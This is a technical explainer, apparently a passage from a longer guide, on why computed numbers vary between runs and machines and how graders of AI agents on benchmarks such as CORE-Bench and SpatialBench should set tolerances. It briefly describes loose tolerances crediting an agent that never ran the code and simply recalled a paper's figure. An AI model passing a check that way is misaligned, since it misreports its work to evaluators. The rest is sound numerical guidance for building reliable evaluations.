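# Grading agents on computed numbers that vary between runs and machines

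## Why one computation can give several correct numbers

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the output and decide what to run next. In many evaluations, the agent receives code, data and a machine, runs a computation and reports a number. A grader, which can be a program or a person, then decides whether the answer is correct by comparing it with a reference value that the evaluation's builders stored beforehand.

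CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes its hardest level, in which the agent gets a paper's README, code and data, with no further instructions for running them, and has to answer questions about the results. For one question, the agent must find the true positive rate on a certain curve where the false positive rate is 0.4. *SpatialBench* (2025), a set of data-analysis tasks from spatial biology, includes an example task in which the agent must report how many cells remain after a filtering step. The reference value is 1,374,915, and the grader accepts any count within 50 of it.

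That 50 is a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference value that the grader accepts. Numerical software usually combines an absolute tolerance, atol, with a relative one, rtol, and accepts an answer x when |x − ref| ≤ atol + rtol·|ref|. A grader needs a tolerance because a computed number, like a laboratory measurement, depends on the conditions that produced it, including the run, the program, the library versions and the machine. Another person who carefully repeats the work may get different last digits, or occasionally different digits near the front.

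The grader can then make two kinds of error. A false failure marks a correct answer wrong, and a false pass marks a wrong, guessed or recalled answer correct. For a fixed reference value, a tighter tolerance produces more false failures and a looser one more false passes. A builder who tracks only one of these rates can always bring it to zero by accepting or rejecting every answer. Both kinds of error violate the requirement that a positive verdict and real success always go together, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls "outcome validity".

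In practice, tolerance checks both reject correct results and accept wrong ones. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, tested correct GPU kernels (small programs that do the arithmetic of neural networks) from the Liger-Kernel library with the default tolerances of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The check rejected 24% of the correct runs, often because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. Shi also describes a test with atol = rtol = 0.5 in vLLM, software for serving language models. The test missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted the kernel's output, though the loose tolerance was not its only weakness, since it also checked only one slice of the output. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make programs run faster, measured false passes by corrupting the correct double-precision output of every program in 17 ways. Its tolerance accepted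 the wrong output in up to 2.1% of cases in one setting and up to 7.0% in another. An extra check on the output as a whole reduced the second figure to 3.2%, and correct builds used at most 3.8% of the deviation that this check allowed.

A false failure marks down an agent that did the work, and a false pass may credit one that never ran the code and remembered the figure from the paper. False failures have occurred in practice. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the benchmark's maintainers had to regrade eight tasks by hand, partly because their grader had penalised small floating-point differences.

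### Floating-point numbers and rounding

A computer holds a real number in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only some of them. A binary floating-point number has the form

y = ± m × 2^(e−t),

where m is a whole number no larger than 2^t − 1, the exponent e sets the scale, and t is the precision, the number of significant bits. (*What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* sets it out in this notation.) With t = 3, for instance, the numbers from 1 up to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and the next ones are 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The gap between neighbours doubles at every power of two, which keeps it roughly proportional to the size of the number.

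The exact result of an addition or a multiplication usually falls between two of these numbers, and the machine rounds it to the nearer one. If it falls exactly halfway, the usual rule picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0. Machine epsilon is the gap between 1 and the next representable number, 2^(1−t). Unit roundoff, written u, is half of that gap, 2^(−t), and it bounds the relative error of one rounding. Some texts use the first name for the second quantity, so it is worth checking which one a formula means before multiplying it into a tolerance. (In Python, `sys.float_info.epsilon` is the full gap.)

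Most code an agent is likely to run uses one or more of four floating-point formats. Scientific code mostly uses double precision. Neural networks mostly use single precision and two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16 (also called bfloat16). Bf16 has three fewer bits of precision than fp16 but has the much wider range of single precision.

| Format | Precision t | Unit roundoff u | Machine epsilon | Gap between neighbours near 1000 |
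|---|---|---|---|---|
| double (fp64) | 53 | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.14 × 10⁻¹³ |
| single (fp32) | 24 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| fp16 | 11 | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.77 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 |
| bf16 | 8 | 3.91 × 10⁻³ | 7.81 × 10⁻³ | 4 |

As the last column shows, a program that works in bf16 cannot return 1001, so it has to return a nearby value such as 1000 or 1004. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example near 1, where 1.00012 becomes about 1.00012004 in single precision and exactly 1 in both 16-bit formats.

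None of this is random. The IEEE 754 standard, which nearly all general-purpose processors follow, requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and the square root to return the exact result, correctly rounded. It requires the same of the fused multiply-add, a multiplication and an addition done with one rounding instead of two. Rounding-error analysis mostly rests on a consequence of this that Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, set out as the standard model:

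computed(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ u,

as long as the result neither overflows nor becomes too small for the format's normal range. So a single addition of the same two doubles gives the same bits on every machine that follows the standard. (Functions such as sine and the exponential are a different matter, since the standard only recommends correct rounding for them, and mathematical libraries differ.) Variation enters when two correct programs, or two runs of one program, do not perform the same operations in the same order.

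### Why the order of addition matters

With real numbers (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). With floating-point numbers it may not, because each grouping rounds a different intermediate value. Anyone with Python can check two cases in double precision. The first is

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

None of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has an exact binary form, so the machine uses the nearest doubles. The exact sum of the stored 0.1 and 0.2 lies halfway between two doubles and, under the tie rule, rounds up to 0.30000000000000004. Adding 0.3 produces a second tie, which also rounds up. In the other grouping, the stored 0.2 and 0.3 add up to exactly 0.5 without rounding, and adding 0.1 then rounds down. The two results are neighbouring doubles, 2^(−53) or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart.

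A grader would need an absurdly tight tolerance to trip over that. The second case is worse:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0
(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

In Python, `(1e16 + 1) - 1e16` returns 0 instead of 1. (The large number is written as `1e16` because Python's integers are exact.) Doubles between 2^53, which is about 9.007 × 10^15, and 2^54 are 2 apart, so 10^16 + 1 lies halfway between the doubles 10^16 and 10^16 + 2. The tie rule rounds it to 10^16, which loses the 1 before the subtraction. This is the only rounding error in the calculation, and it is 1 part in 10^16, which is within the unit roundoff, but the answer is off by 100%.

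In a narrow format, the order of addition can change the sum even for ordinary-looking numbers. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, where the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. In single precision, the two orders give the same result to the last bit.

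Means, variances, matrix products and loss functions all contain reductions, which are operations that combine many numbers into one, such as a sum. A parallel program splits a long reduction into blocks, hands the blocks to different processor cores and adds up the partial sums. Boldo and colleagues explain that the result stops being reproducible when the program sets the block sizes as it runs, according to which cores are free.

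In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues measured how much the order of addition changes a double-precision sum. They drew lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, summed each list in its stored order, then shuffled it and summed it again. For a hundred numbers the two sums differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and for a million by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They also ran one parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor, with the same program and inputs, and got five different values, from 2.3542548638889717 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.3542548638889731 × 10⁻⁷. A version that forced a fixed order gave the same value all ten times. Some correctness tests in CP2K, a quantum-mechanical simulation program, have tolerances as low as 10⁻¹⁴, and reordering a sum can change it by more than that even when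 the code has no error.

All five values are correct if the task was to add up the numbers in double precision and did not specify an order. Shi defines a specification as the intended mathematics together with a "precision plan", which fixes the formats of stored values and the places where rounding happens. The specification leaves open the order and grouping of every reduction, the division into blocks and the use of fused multiply-adds. Every output that some permitted choice can produce is legal, so the correct answer is a set of numbers. A program that stores its partial sums in a lower precision than the plan prescribes adds roundings that the plan does not allow, so its output may fall outside the set.

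### Conditioning and cancellation

How far apart the correct answers can lie depends on the problem more than on the machine. Conditioning is the name for how strongly a small change in the input, or in an intermediate value, changes the result. For a smooth function f of one number x, a small relative change in x produces a relative change in f(x) that is larger by the factor

κ = |x · f′(x) / f(x)|,

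the condition number. For the square root κ is one half, so the operation shrinks relative errors. For f(x) = x − 1 at x = 1.0001, κ is about 10,000, and four correct digits disappear.

For a sum s of n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, the classical worst-case bound on the computed value ŝ is

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γₙ = nu / (1 − nu).

The error scales with the sizes of the terms. The result may be tiny all the same, if positive and negative terms cancel. Dividing both sides by |s| gives the relative error, and the factor that then multiplies γₙ is

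(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) / |x₁ + … + xₙ|,

which is the condition number of the sum. For 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 it equals 1, and the bound promises a relative error below about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ in any order. For 10^16, 1 and −10^16 it is about 2 × 10^16, and the bound on the relative error comes out near 7. A bound above 1 promises nothing, not even the right sign, and one of the two orders did in fact lose the whole answer. Shi draws the consequence for tests: under cancellation the relative error of a correct program has no upper limit, so no fixed rtol is safe for every input.

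Subtracting two close numbers exposes errors that were already in them. The subtraction itself is exact when the two floating-point numbers lie within a factor of two of each other; Boldo and colleagues give a short proof. For example, single-precision numbers near 1000 are about 0.000061 apart, so the machine stores 1000.0001 as roughly 1000.000122, which is correct to about 2 parts in 10^8. Subtracting 1000 adds no error, but the result is 0.000122 instead of 0.0001, which is 22% off. Reported results are often differences like this, such as a treatment effect between two group means or an energy gap between two states of a molecule.

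Long sums can drift from the true value even without cancellation. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but the blog post *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018) points out that in floating-point arithmetic the running total eventually becomes so large that the next term no longer changes it. Readers of the post who ran the loop found that the total stops at 5.0625 after 65 terms in bf16, at about 7.086 after 513 in fp16, and at about 15.404 after about two million in single precision. Every term is positive, so the condition number is 1, but the bf16 total is still 6% above the true sum of its 65 terms (4.759) because the sum is long and the format is coarse.

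Rounding errors in the same correct program can also be much larger on some inputs than on others. Shi looked at a kernel for the backward pass of RMSNorm, a neural network operation that divides each row of numbers by its root mean square. On ordinary random inputs, correct implementations matched the PyTorch reference within atol = rtol = 0.00625. On rows whose mean square was close to zero, both tolerances had to be 0.125, twenty times as large, because dividing by a very small number enlarges earlier rounding errors. A tolerance fitted to the ordinary rows would fail correct work on the others, and one wide enough for both would miss mistakes on the ordinary rows.

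Some computations contain a jump, such as a count of items above a threshold, a choice of the largest value, or a branch in the code. Close to the jump, a difference in the last bit can change the result entirely. Language models that always take the most probable next word (greedy decoding) are an extreme example, since one changed word alters everything after it. Yuan and colleagues show two runs on the same question that diverge at one word. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. They also ran four models on several benchmarks under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bf16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations. In single precision, accuracy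 did not vary. The bf16 result was the worst case they found, and the same model varied by only about one point on a different mathematics benchmark. Still, an agent that has to run such a model and report its accuracy could do everything right and get a number that differs from the reference value in the first digit.

### Numerical variation, random seeds and the agent

Numerical variation is the difference in results that comes from rounding and the order of operations. It persists even when the inputs, code and random numbers are the same. It can appear between repeated runs on one machine (run-to-run variation) or between machines or software versions (machine-to-machine variation).

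Many programs also draw random numbers on purpose, to resample a data set, set a network's starting weights, or simulate a process. A seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes those draws repeatable. Without a fixed seed, how much the results vary depends on the statistics of the method, and a wider number format does not reduce that variation. One CORE-Bench task requires a p-value from a bootstrap, a calculation that resamples the data many times. Nadgir and colleagues found that the script sets its seed at the very beginning, so an agent that reruns only the bootstrap step gets different random samples on each run. The agent may also take a different approach on each attempt, so it can solve a task once and fail it the next time even with a flawless grader.

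Fixing the seed does not remove numerical variation. Yuan and colleagues got their differing accuracies without any random sampling, and they note that changing the order of computation can even alter the sequence of random numbers that a fixed seed produces.

These kinds of variation can be hard to tell apart. Another CORE-Bench task asks for the label of the highest line in a plot, and three runs during construction all gave the same answer. Several agents later failed it with no visible mistake in their work, so Nadgir and colleagues ran the script twice more and found that the answer changes between runs. Three agreeing runs are weak evidence that an answer is stable, because a script that gives a minority answer one time in five will still give the same answer in all three runs about half the time. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.4 also comes out differently under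 Python 3.12 with newer libraries than under the Python 3.6 of the paper's original runs. The cause could be rounding or a slight change in a library function's default behavior, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

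## Finding what makes the number move

Finding the cause means changing one condition of the run at a time and checking whether the digits change. The comparison should use the full stored value, because programs usually print fewer digits than they hold. In Python, `x.hex()` shows a floating-point number exactly, and comparing checksums shows whether two arrays differ. Each repeat should restart the program, because some libraries choose an algorithm at the first call and keep it until the program ends.

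### Threads and scheduling

A thread is a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others on a separate processor core. When a sum is split across threads, each thread produces one partial sum, so the thread count changes how the terms are grouped. Many libraries start one thread per core by default, so an agent in a four-core container and a builder at a 32-core workstation may group the same terms differently.

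Even with a fixed number of threads, the order in which they finish can vary. OpenMP, a standard way of dividing loops among threads, lets a program combine their partial results in any order. That is why Shanmugavelu and colleagues got five different values from ten runs of one sum. Their repeatable version used OpenMP's `ordered` directive, which makes the threads take turns in loop order, so the additions no longer run in parallel.

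If setting `OMP_NUM_THREADS=1` before the program starts makes the variation disappear, threads caused it. Some libraries give repeatable results with more threads, as long as the number stays the same. Intel's *Reproducibility Conditions* (2025) asks users of oneMKL, a library of linear algebra and related routines, to specify the number of threads and to set `MKL_DYNAMIC` and `OMP_DYNAMIC` to `FALSE` so that the software cannot change the number during the run. Intel does not guarantee repeatable results from oneMKL in programs that use Threading Building Blocks, another of its threading systems.

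### Atomic additions on GPUs

A GPU runs thousands of threads, and many of them may add to the same total. Atomic addition ensures that no contribution is lost, but the order of the additions depends on which thread reaches the total first. Running the same program again on the same GPU can therefore change the last digits of the total.

A plain sum on a GPU can be made repeatable with little or no loss of speed. Shanmugavelu and colleagues compared several ways to write a double-precision sum. One used an atomic addition for every number. Another added the numbers within each block in a fixed order and used atomic additions only for the block totals. The rest fixed the order throughout, for example by having the last block to finish add up all the stored totals. On an NVIDIA V100, a hundred sums of about 4.2 million numbers took 872 milliseconds with atomic additions alone, 6.456 with atomic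 additions for the block totals, and 6.469 with a fixed order throughout. On the newer GH200, the fixed-order versions were 4.5% to 7.8% slower than the fastest version, and on an AMD Mi250X a fixed-order version was the fastest.

Another experiment measured how the deviations spread by summing each of 100 arrays of a million numbers 10,000 times. When only the block totals used atomic additions, the deviations from the fixed-order sum approached a normal distribution, whose mean and width depended on the data and the GPU family. When every addition was atomic, the distribution was not normal. A builder who measures the spread on one GPU and allows three standard deviations is assuming that the spread is the same on other GPUs and that the deviations are normally distributed, and neither assumption held throughout this experiment.

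Some PyTorch operations contain atomic additions. The same researchers took the operations that PyTorch's documentation listed as non-deterministic and ran them 10,000 times on an H100. Only a handful gave results that varied. The largest average relative difference, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, came from `index_add`, which adds rows of one array into chosen rows of another.

`torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use a repeatable algorithm where it has one and stop with an error where it doesn't. The documentation is not always reliable about which operations have one. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) shows `index_add` stopping with an error on a GPU, but NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* mentions a deterministic version, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed one. Running the operation with this setting on shows whether the installed version of PyTorch supports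 it. The deterministic version may be slower. In Shanmugavelu and colleagues' test, `index_add` took 161 microseconds in the deterministic version and 12.8 in the ordinary one.

To see the effect on a whole task, they trained a small neural network 1,000 times on identical inputs to sort 2,708 scientific publications into seven classes. `index_add` was the only source of variation. All 1,000 networks ended with different weights, although their losses were similar. A question about the loss might therefore have been gradeable, but one about a single weight would have had 1,000 answers. Deterministic training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18.

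### Libraries that choose their own algorithm

NVIDIA's cuDNN library has several algorithms for convolution, the main operation in image networks. An optional feature times them on the first call with a new input size and then uses the fastest for the rest of the process. Timings fluctuate, so the next run may use another algorithm even on the same machine. Repeating the calculation within one process will not reveal this.

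Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` makes cuDNN choose the same convolution algorithm on each run. That algorithm may still give results that vary from run to run, and setting `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True` prevents this by restricting cuDNN to deterministic algorithms. Users who set only one often believe they have fixed both problems.

GPU libraries make a similar choice when they multiply matrices. Each entry of the result is a long sum, which the library may split into parts to use more of the processor. The number of parts can depend on the GPU and the shapes of the matrices. Adding one item to a batch can therefore change the last digits of the results for all the others, which is one reason Yuan and colleagues varied batch size. Running the same item alone and in a batch shows whether this is happening, and the remedy is to fix the batch size and padding.

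PyTorch also picks among four implementations of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. According to the PyTorch notes, all four are deterministic when a model only produces output, but three can vary in the backward pass, which computes the gradients for training. PyTorch does not guarantee bit-identical results between implementations, because each adds numbers in a different order. `sdpa_kernel` restricts which implementations PyTorch can pick. With `warn_only=True`, the deterministic setting prints a warning for the three that can vary but does not remove the variation.

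### Vector width and processor dispatch

A modern processor core can add several pairs of numbers with one instruction. For a long sum, it keeps several running totals, called lanes, and combines them at the end. Older vector instructions on Intel processors hold two doubles, AVX2 holds four and AVX-512 holds eight. Consider the list 10^16, 1, −10^16, 1, whose exact sum is 2:

- One running total loses the first 1 and gives 1.
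- Two lanes add 10^16 to −10^16 and 1 to 1, and give 2.
- Four lanes, combined in neighbouring pairs, lose both ones and give 0.

All three programs add the same four numbers correctly in double precision.

Linear-algebra libraries check the processor when they start and choose code to suit it, which is called dispatch. The same program file can therefore give different results on two machines, even if each machine gives the same result on every run. Intel's *Obtaining Numerically Reproducible Results* (2025) also lists the alignment of arrays in memory as a cause of changes in the order of operations.

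Intel's remedy is a mode called conditional numerical reproducibility. According to *Getting Started with Conditional Numerical Reproducibility*, setting `MKL_CBWR=AVX2` gives the same results on every Intel processor with AVX2, as long as the thread count stays fixed. `MKL_CBWR=COMPATIBLE` extends this to compatible processors from other makers. A strict mode also allows the thread count to change, but only for a few matrix routines.

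Switching between these settings on one machine is an easy test because it imitates a change of processor, but it only works if the program uses oneMKL. Most standard NumPy packages come with OpenBLAS instead, which doesn't read `MKL_CBWR`. Its equivalent variable is `OPENBLAS_CORETYPE`. `numpy.show_config()` prints which library NumPy uses.

### Fused multiply-add and compiler flags

If a compiler uses a fused multiply-add, the program doesn't round the product before adding. Take x = y = 1 + 2^−30 in double precision and compute √(x·x − y·y). Without fusing, both squares round to the same number and the result is 0. If the compiler fuses the first product, the program subtracts the rounded y² from the exact x², which leaves 2^−60, and the square root is 2^−30, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the compiler fuses the second product, the difference is −2^−60 and the square root is NaN (not a number).

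The GCC compiler fuses multiplications and additions by default when the target processor has an instruction for it. Ordinary builds for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors do not assume that the instruction exists, but builds for 64-bit Arm do, as do builds with `-march=native` on a recent processor. The same source code can therefore behave differently on a laptop and a server. Rebuilding with `-ffp-contract=off`, or with `--fmad=false` for NVIDIA's GPU compiler, tests whether fusing is the cause. These flags somewhat slow code that is mostly multiplications and additions.

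`-ffast-math` goes further and lets the compiler reorder sums as if arithmetic were exact. Removing it usually prevents the compiler from spreading a sum over vector lanes, so a long sum may run several times slower. Compiler effects do not cause differences between runs of the same build, and flags on the agent's code do not change precompiled libraries.

### Elementary functions

In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) compared 13 mathematical libraries. They measured errors in ulps, where one ulp is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers near the result. A correctly rounded function is never off by more than half an ulp. For functions of one single-precision number, they tried every possible input. In double precision, they searched for inputs that produce large errors, so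 the largest errors may exceed those they found.

For the exponential in double precision, the largest known error was 0.511 ulp in the GNU C library and 1.50 in Microsoft's. Differences of that size matter only if a later step enlarges them. The power function x^y was off by 636 ulps in OpenLibm, but that is a relative error of at most about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. The error was much larger for the Bessel function J₀, which occurs in problems with circular symmetry. Near its first zero, at about 2.405, the GNU library's result was wrong by 4.5 × 10¹⁴ ulps, or at least 5% of the value, while the largest known error in Intel's library was 0.6 ulp. The absolute error is tiny because the function is almost zero there, but a purely relative tolerance would fail one of the two libraries.

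The same library can also give different results on different processors. Gladman and colleagues explain that some libraries run different code on different processors, and that a few instructions, such as the approximate reciprocal square root, give different results on Intel and AMD chips. A container fixes the library version but not the processor.

Two correctly rounded versions of a function must agree on every bit, because each input has only one correctly rounded result. Libraries are adopting correctly rounded functions, which itself changes results between versions. The GNU library had 21 correctly rounded single-precision functions when Gladman and colleagues updated their comparison in February 2025, and 31 by August. For double precision, Zimmermann (2026), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, reported in February that at least one library had a correctly rounded version of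 every one-argument function in the C99 standard except atan, cosh, sinh and tanh. Zimmermann also noted that by August, Intel's library let users choose between its default logarithm, `log`, and a correctly rounded one, `cr_log`.

GPU code often uses faster approximations. Shi notes that Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, replaces the single-precision exponential with an approximate instruction and division with a version whose permitted error exceeds half an ulp, so even division is not correctly rounded. Evaluating an elementary function on both machines with inputs saved from one of them shows whether the results differ. Linking both programs to the same correctly rounded function removes the difference.

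### Reduced-precision modes

NVIDIA GPUs since 2020 have a mode called TF32 for multiplying single-precision matrices. It rounds each input to 11 significant bits, the precision of fp16, and adds up the products in single precision. The arrays still report their type as single precision, so you can't tell from the type whether TF32 was used. Near 1, the gap between TF32 numbers is 2^−10, or about 0.00098, so 1.0004 rounds to 1. Multiplying 1.0004 by 1000 therefore gives 1000 in TF32 and about 1000.4 in ordinary single precision.

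TF32 results repeat exactly from run to run, and PyTorch's deterministic setting does not turn TF32 off. Its effect shows up when the builder uses an older GPU or a CPU and the agent uses a newer GPU. A relative difference near 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³ between two nominally single-precision programs strongly suggests TF32. Setting the environment variable `NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE=0` disables TF32 in NVIDIA's libraries, but makes programs that mostly multiply matrices much slower.

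### Where a deterministic setting holds

A setting that makes one machine repeat its answer may not make another machine give the same answer. The forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* quotes the documentation of that period for cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear-algebra library. The documentation guaranteed identical bits on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of multiprocessors (the units that run the threads), but not across versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software. In *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, Icey ran the same program file on two types of GPU and got dot products that differed by 2^−16 or 2^−15. If the dot products were in the low hundreds, they differed by one or two units in the last place.

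CUB, NVIDIA's library of parallel building blocks, has a determinism level called `gpu_to_gpu` that guarantees identical sums on different GPUs. It groups the numbers into a fixed number of exponent ranges, three by default, and accumulates them in a fixed structure.

| Setting | Where results stay identical | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | Same device, platform and PyTorch release, with seeds fixed | In Shanmugavelu and colleagues' network, training took 2.7 times as long and inference 1.8 times |
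| `MKL_CBWR=AVX2` | Intel processors with AVX2, with the same program file and thread count | Intel gives 10–20%, and more than half in some cases |
| `MKL_CBWR=COMPATIBLE` | Intel and compatible processors with SSE2, under the same conditions | As above; it also gives up newer instructions |
| oneMKL's GPU mode, for some matrix routines | Intel GPUs with the same product name | Depends on the routine |
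| cuBLAS by default (CUDA 9.1 period) | Same GPU architecture, number of multiprocessors and CUDA version | None |
| CUB, `gpu_to_gpu` | Different NVIDIA GPUs | Extra work to sort numbers into ranges |

A setting meant to make results reproducible may depend on another setting or on the hardware. In the forum thread *Reproducibility not possible despite following PyTorch guidelines*, PyTorch's deterministic mode stops with an error until the user sets `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8`. The 2026 notes no longer mention this variable. Intel promises the same results on every Intel GPU on its introductory page, but only between GPUs with the same product name on its detailed page. It is safer to rely on the narrower promise.

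PyTorch does not guarantee the same results across releases, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds. Keeping library versions the same requires a container or a list of exact versions. Deterministic settings make a program return the same one of several correct answers on every run. They don't improve accuracy, and an agent with different hardware may still get a different correct answer.

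### How a last-bit difference grows

Some calculations shrink rounding errors. Newton's method for a square root, for instance, corrects a small error from one step in the next step. Other calculations turn a difference in the sixteenth digit into one that any grader would detect.

An iterative solver's stopping rule can turn a tiny difference between runs into a much larger one. Suppose a solver halves its error at every step and stops once the error falls below 10⁻⁶. In one run, the error reaches 0.9999999999 × 10⁻⁶ and the solver stops. In another, the error reaches 1.0000000001 × 10⁻⁶, so the solver takes one more step and ends near 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. Both answers satisfy the rule, but they differ by about 5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 2.5 billion times the difference of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ before the extra step. A tighter stopping rule makes the gap smaller.

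An iterative solver can also carry errors from one step into the next. The conjugate gradient method, which solves large systems of equations, uses sums over all the unknowns to choose the direction and length of each step. Shanmugavelu and colleagues cite earlier work on the Cray XMT, a machine built to run many threads at once, in which accumulated errors approached or exceeded 20% after six or seven iterations in double precision.

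Rounding differences grow immediately at a threshold. A filter that keeps values above 0.6 will keep or drop an item whose value is computed as 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3, depending on the order of the additions. This changes the count by one, which is within SpatialBench's tolerance of 50 cells. But if the program then clusters the remaining cells, that one cell may change the cluster labels, and a tolerance on the count no longer helps.

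Chaotic systems enlarge small differences at almost every step. One example is the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies a small error in x by |4 − 8x|, the size of the derivative. Starting from x = 0.3, the first six factors are 1.6, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95, 3.82 and 3.30. Their product is about 65, close to the 64 that six doublings would give.

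The doubling is exact in another variable. Write x = sin²(πθ). Since 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ), one step of the map replaces θ with 2θ, and any error in θ doubles. An error that starts at 2^−53 therefore has a typical size of 2^(n−53) after n steps:

| Steps | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 0.125 |
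| 52 | 0.5 |

Every step also adds a new rounding error, but later errors have less time to grow, so the first few dominate. A program that computes `4*x*(1-x)` and one that computes `4*x - 4*x*x` typically agree to about six decimal places until step 33 or so. After the low fifties, their values are unrelated. In single precision, the error starts at 2^−24 and reaches one half after 23 steps, so the 29 extra bits of double precision give 29 more steps. A more precise reference value does not help an agent that works in double precision. A grader of chaotic output has to compare something steadier, such as a long-run average.

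### File order and unset seeds

Some variation comes from the order of the data rather than from rounding. Python's `os.listdir` and `glob` list files in an order that depends on the file system. If a script joins the files into one table and then uses a fixed seed to split the rows into training and test data, the same seed can select different rows on another machine. The accuracy may then change by several percentage points. Each machine produces the same result on every run, so this looks like a hardware difference. Comparing checksums of the joined table across machines reveals the different order, and sorting the file list with `sorted()` fixes it. Sets of strings in Python cause a similar problem, because their order can change each time Python starts unless `PYTHONHASHSEED` is set to a fixed value.

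It is easy to seed some random number generators and miss others. According to the PyTorch notes, PyTorch's generator, Python's generator and NumPy's global generator each need a seed, as do any separate NumPy generator objects and the worker processes that load data. It also isn't always obvious that a function draws random numbers. For example, `torch.svd_lowrank`, which approximates a matrix by a simpler one, may give different results on two consecutive calls with the same input.

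Rerunning in double instead of single precision helps tell variation caused by rounding from the other kind, because it shrinks only the rounding errors, by a factor of about 500 million. The test can mislead when the program is chaotic or has a value right at a threshold, because even a double-precision error may then grow large.

Uninitialised memory, which a program reads without having written to it, is a third problem that can be mistaken for ordinary numerical variation. PyTorch's deterministic mode fills such memory with a known value by default. This stops the variation but doesn't fix the bug, so the number is repeatable but may still be wrong.

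### A diagnostic order

The cheapest tests come first, and each one narrows down what the next has to explain.

1. **Repeat the program unchanged** on one machine, starting a new process each time. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that occurs one time in five takes 14 runs. If the runs differ, check seeds and file order before anything else. If they all agree, go to step 4.
2. **Run it with one thread.** If the variation stops, the cause is the threads on the CPU. This step does not affect the order of additions on a GPU.
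3. **Turn on deterministic mode**, with `warn_only=False` in PyTorch. An error message here is useful, because it names an operation that can vary. If the variation stops, turn the settings off one at a time until it returns.
4. **Try another machine** with the same container, data and thread count. Use the same processor and GPU model first, then different ones. If only the different models disagree, turn off TF32 and fix the code path of the linear-algebra library, in separate runs.
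5. **Try other library versions** on the original machine, changing one package at a time. Changing the machine and the versions together would leave two explanations for any difference.

When two causes are active at once, removing only one of them may appear to do nothing. It then helps to apply every setting together and remove them one by one. If the runs still differ with every setting applied, the next step is to save the intermediate arrays from two runs and find the first pair whose bits differ. The operation that produced that pair introduced the difference, which may not become large until much later in the program.

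## Writing a question whose numerical answer is defined

Deterministic settings can make a program repeat its answer, but they don't remove ambiguity from the question. A builder has to decide which answers count as correct, choose a quantity on which correct programs agree, and give the agent enough information to compute it.

### Three meanings of a correct value

"The correct value" can mean the exact mathematical result of a specification, the output of a named program on a named machine, or any result that an acceptable implementation produces. Suppose the prompt asks for the double-precision sum of the earlier list, 10^16, 1, −10^16, 1. The builder stored 1, which is what the built-in `sum` gives in Python 3.11. An agent that runs the same line in Python 3.12 or later gets 2, because `sum` now keeps track of the digits that each addition loses. A program with four vector lanes gives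 0.

| Agent's answer | Exact result (2) | Output of Python 3.11 (1) | Any acceptable implementation (0, 1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, from `sum` in Python 3.12 | correct | wrong | correct |
| 1, from `sum` in Python 3.11 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 0, from four vector lanes | wrong | wrong | correct |

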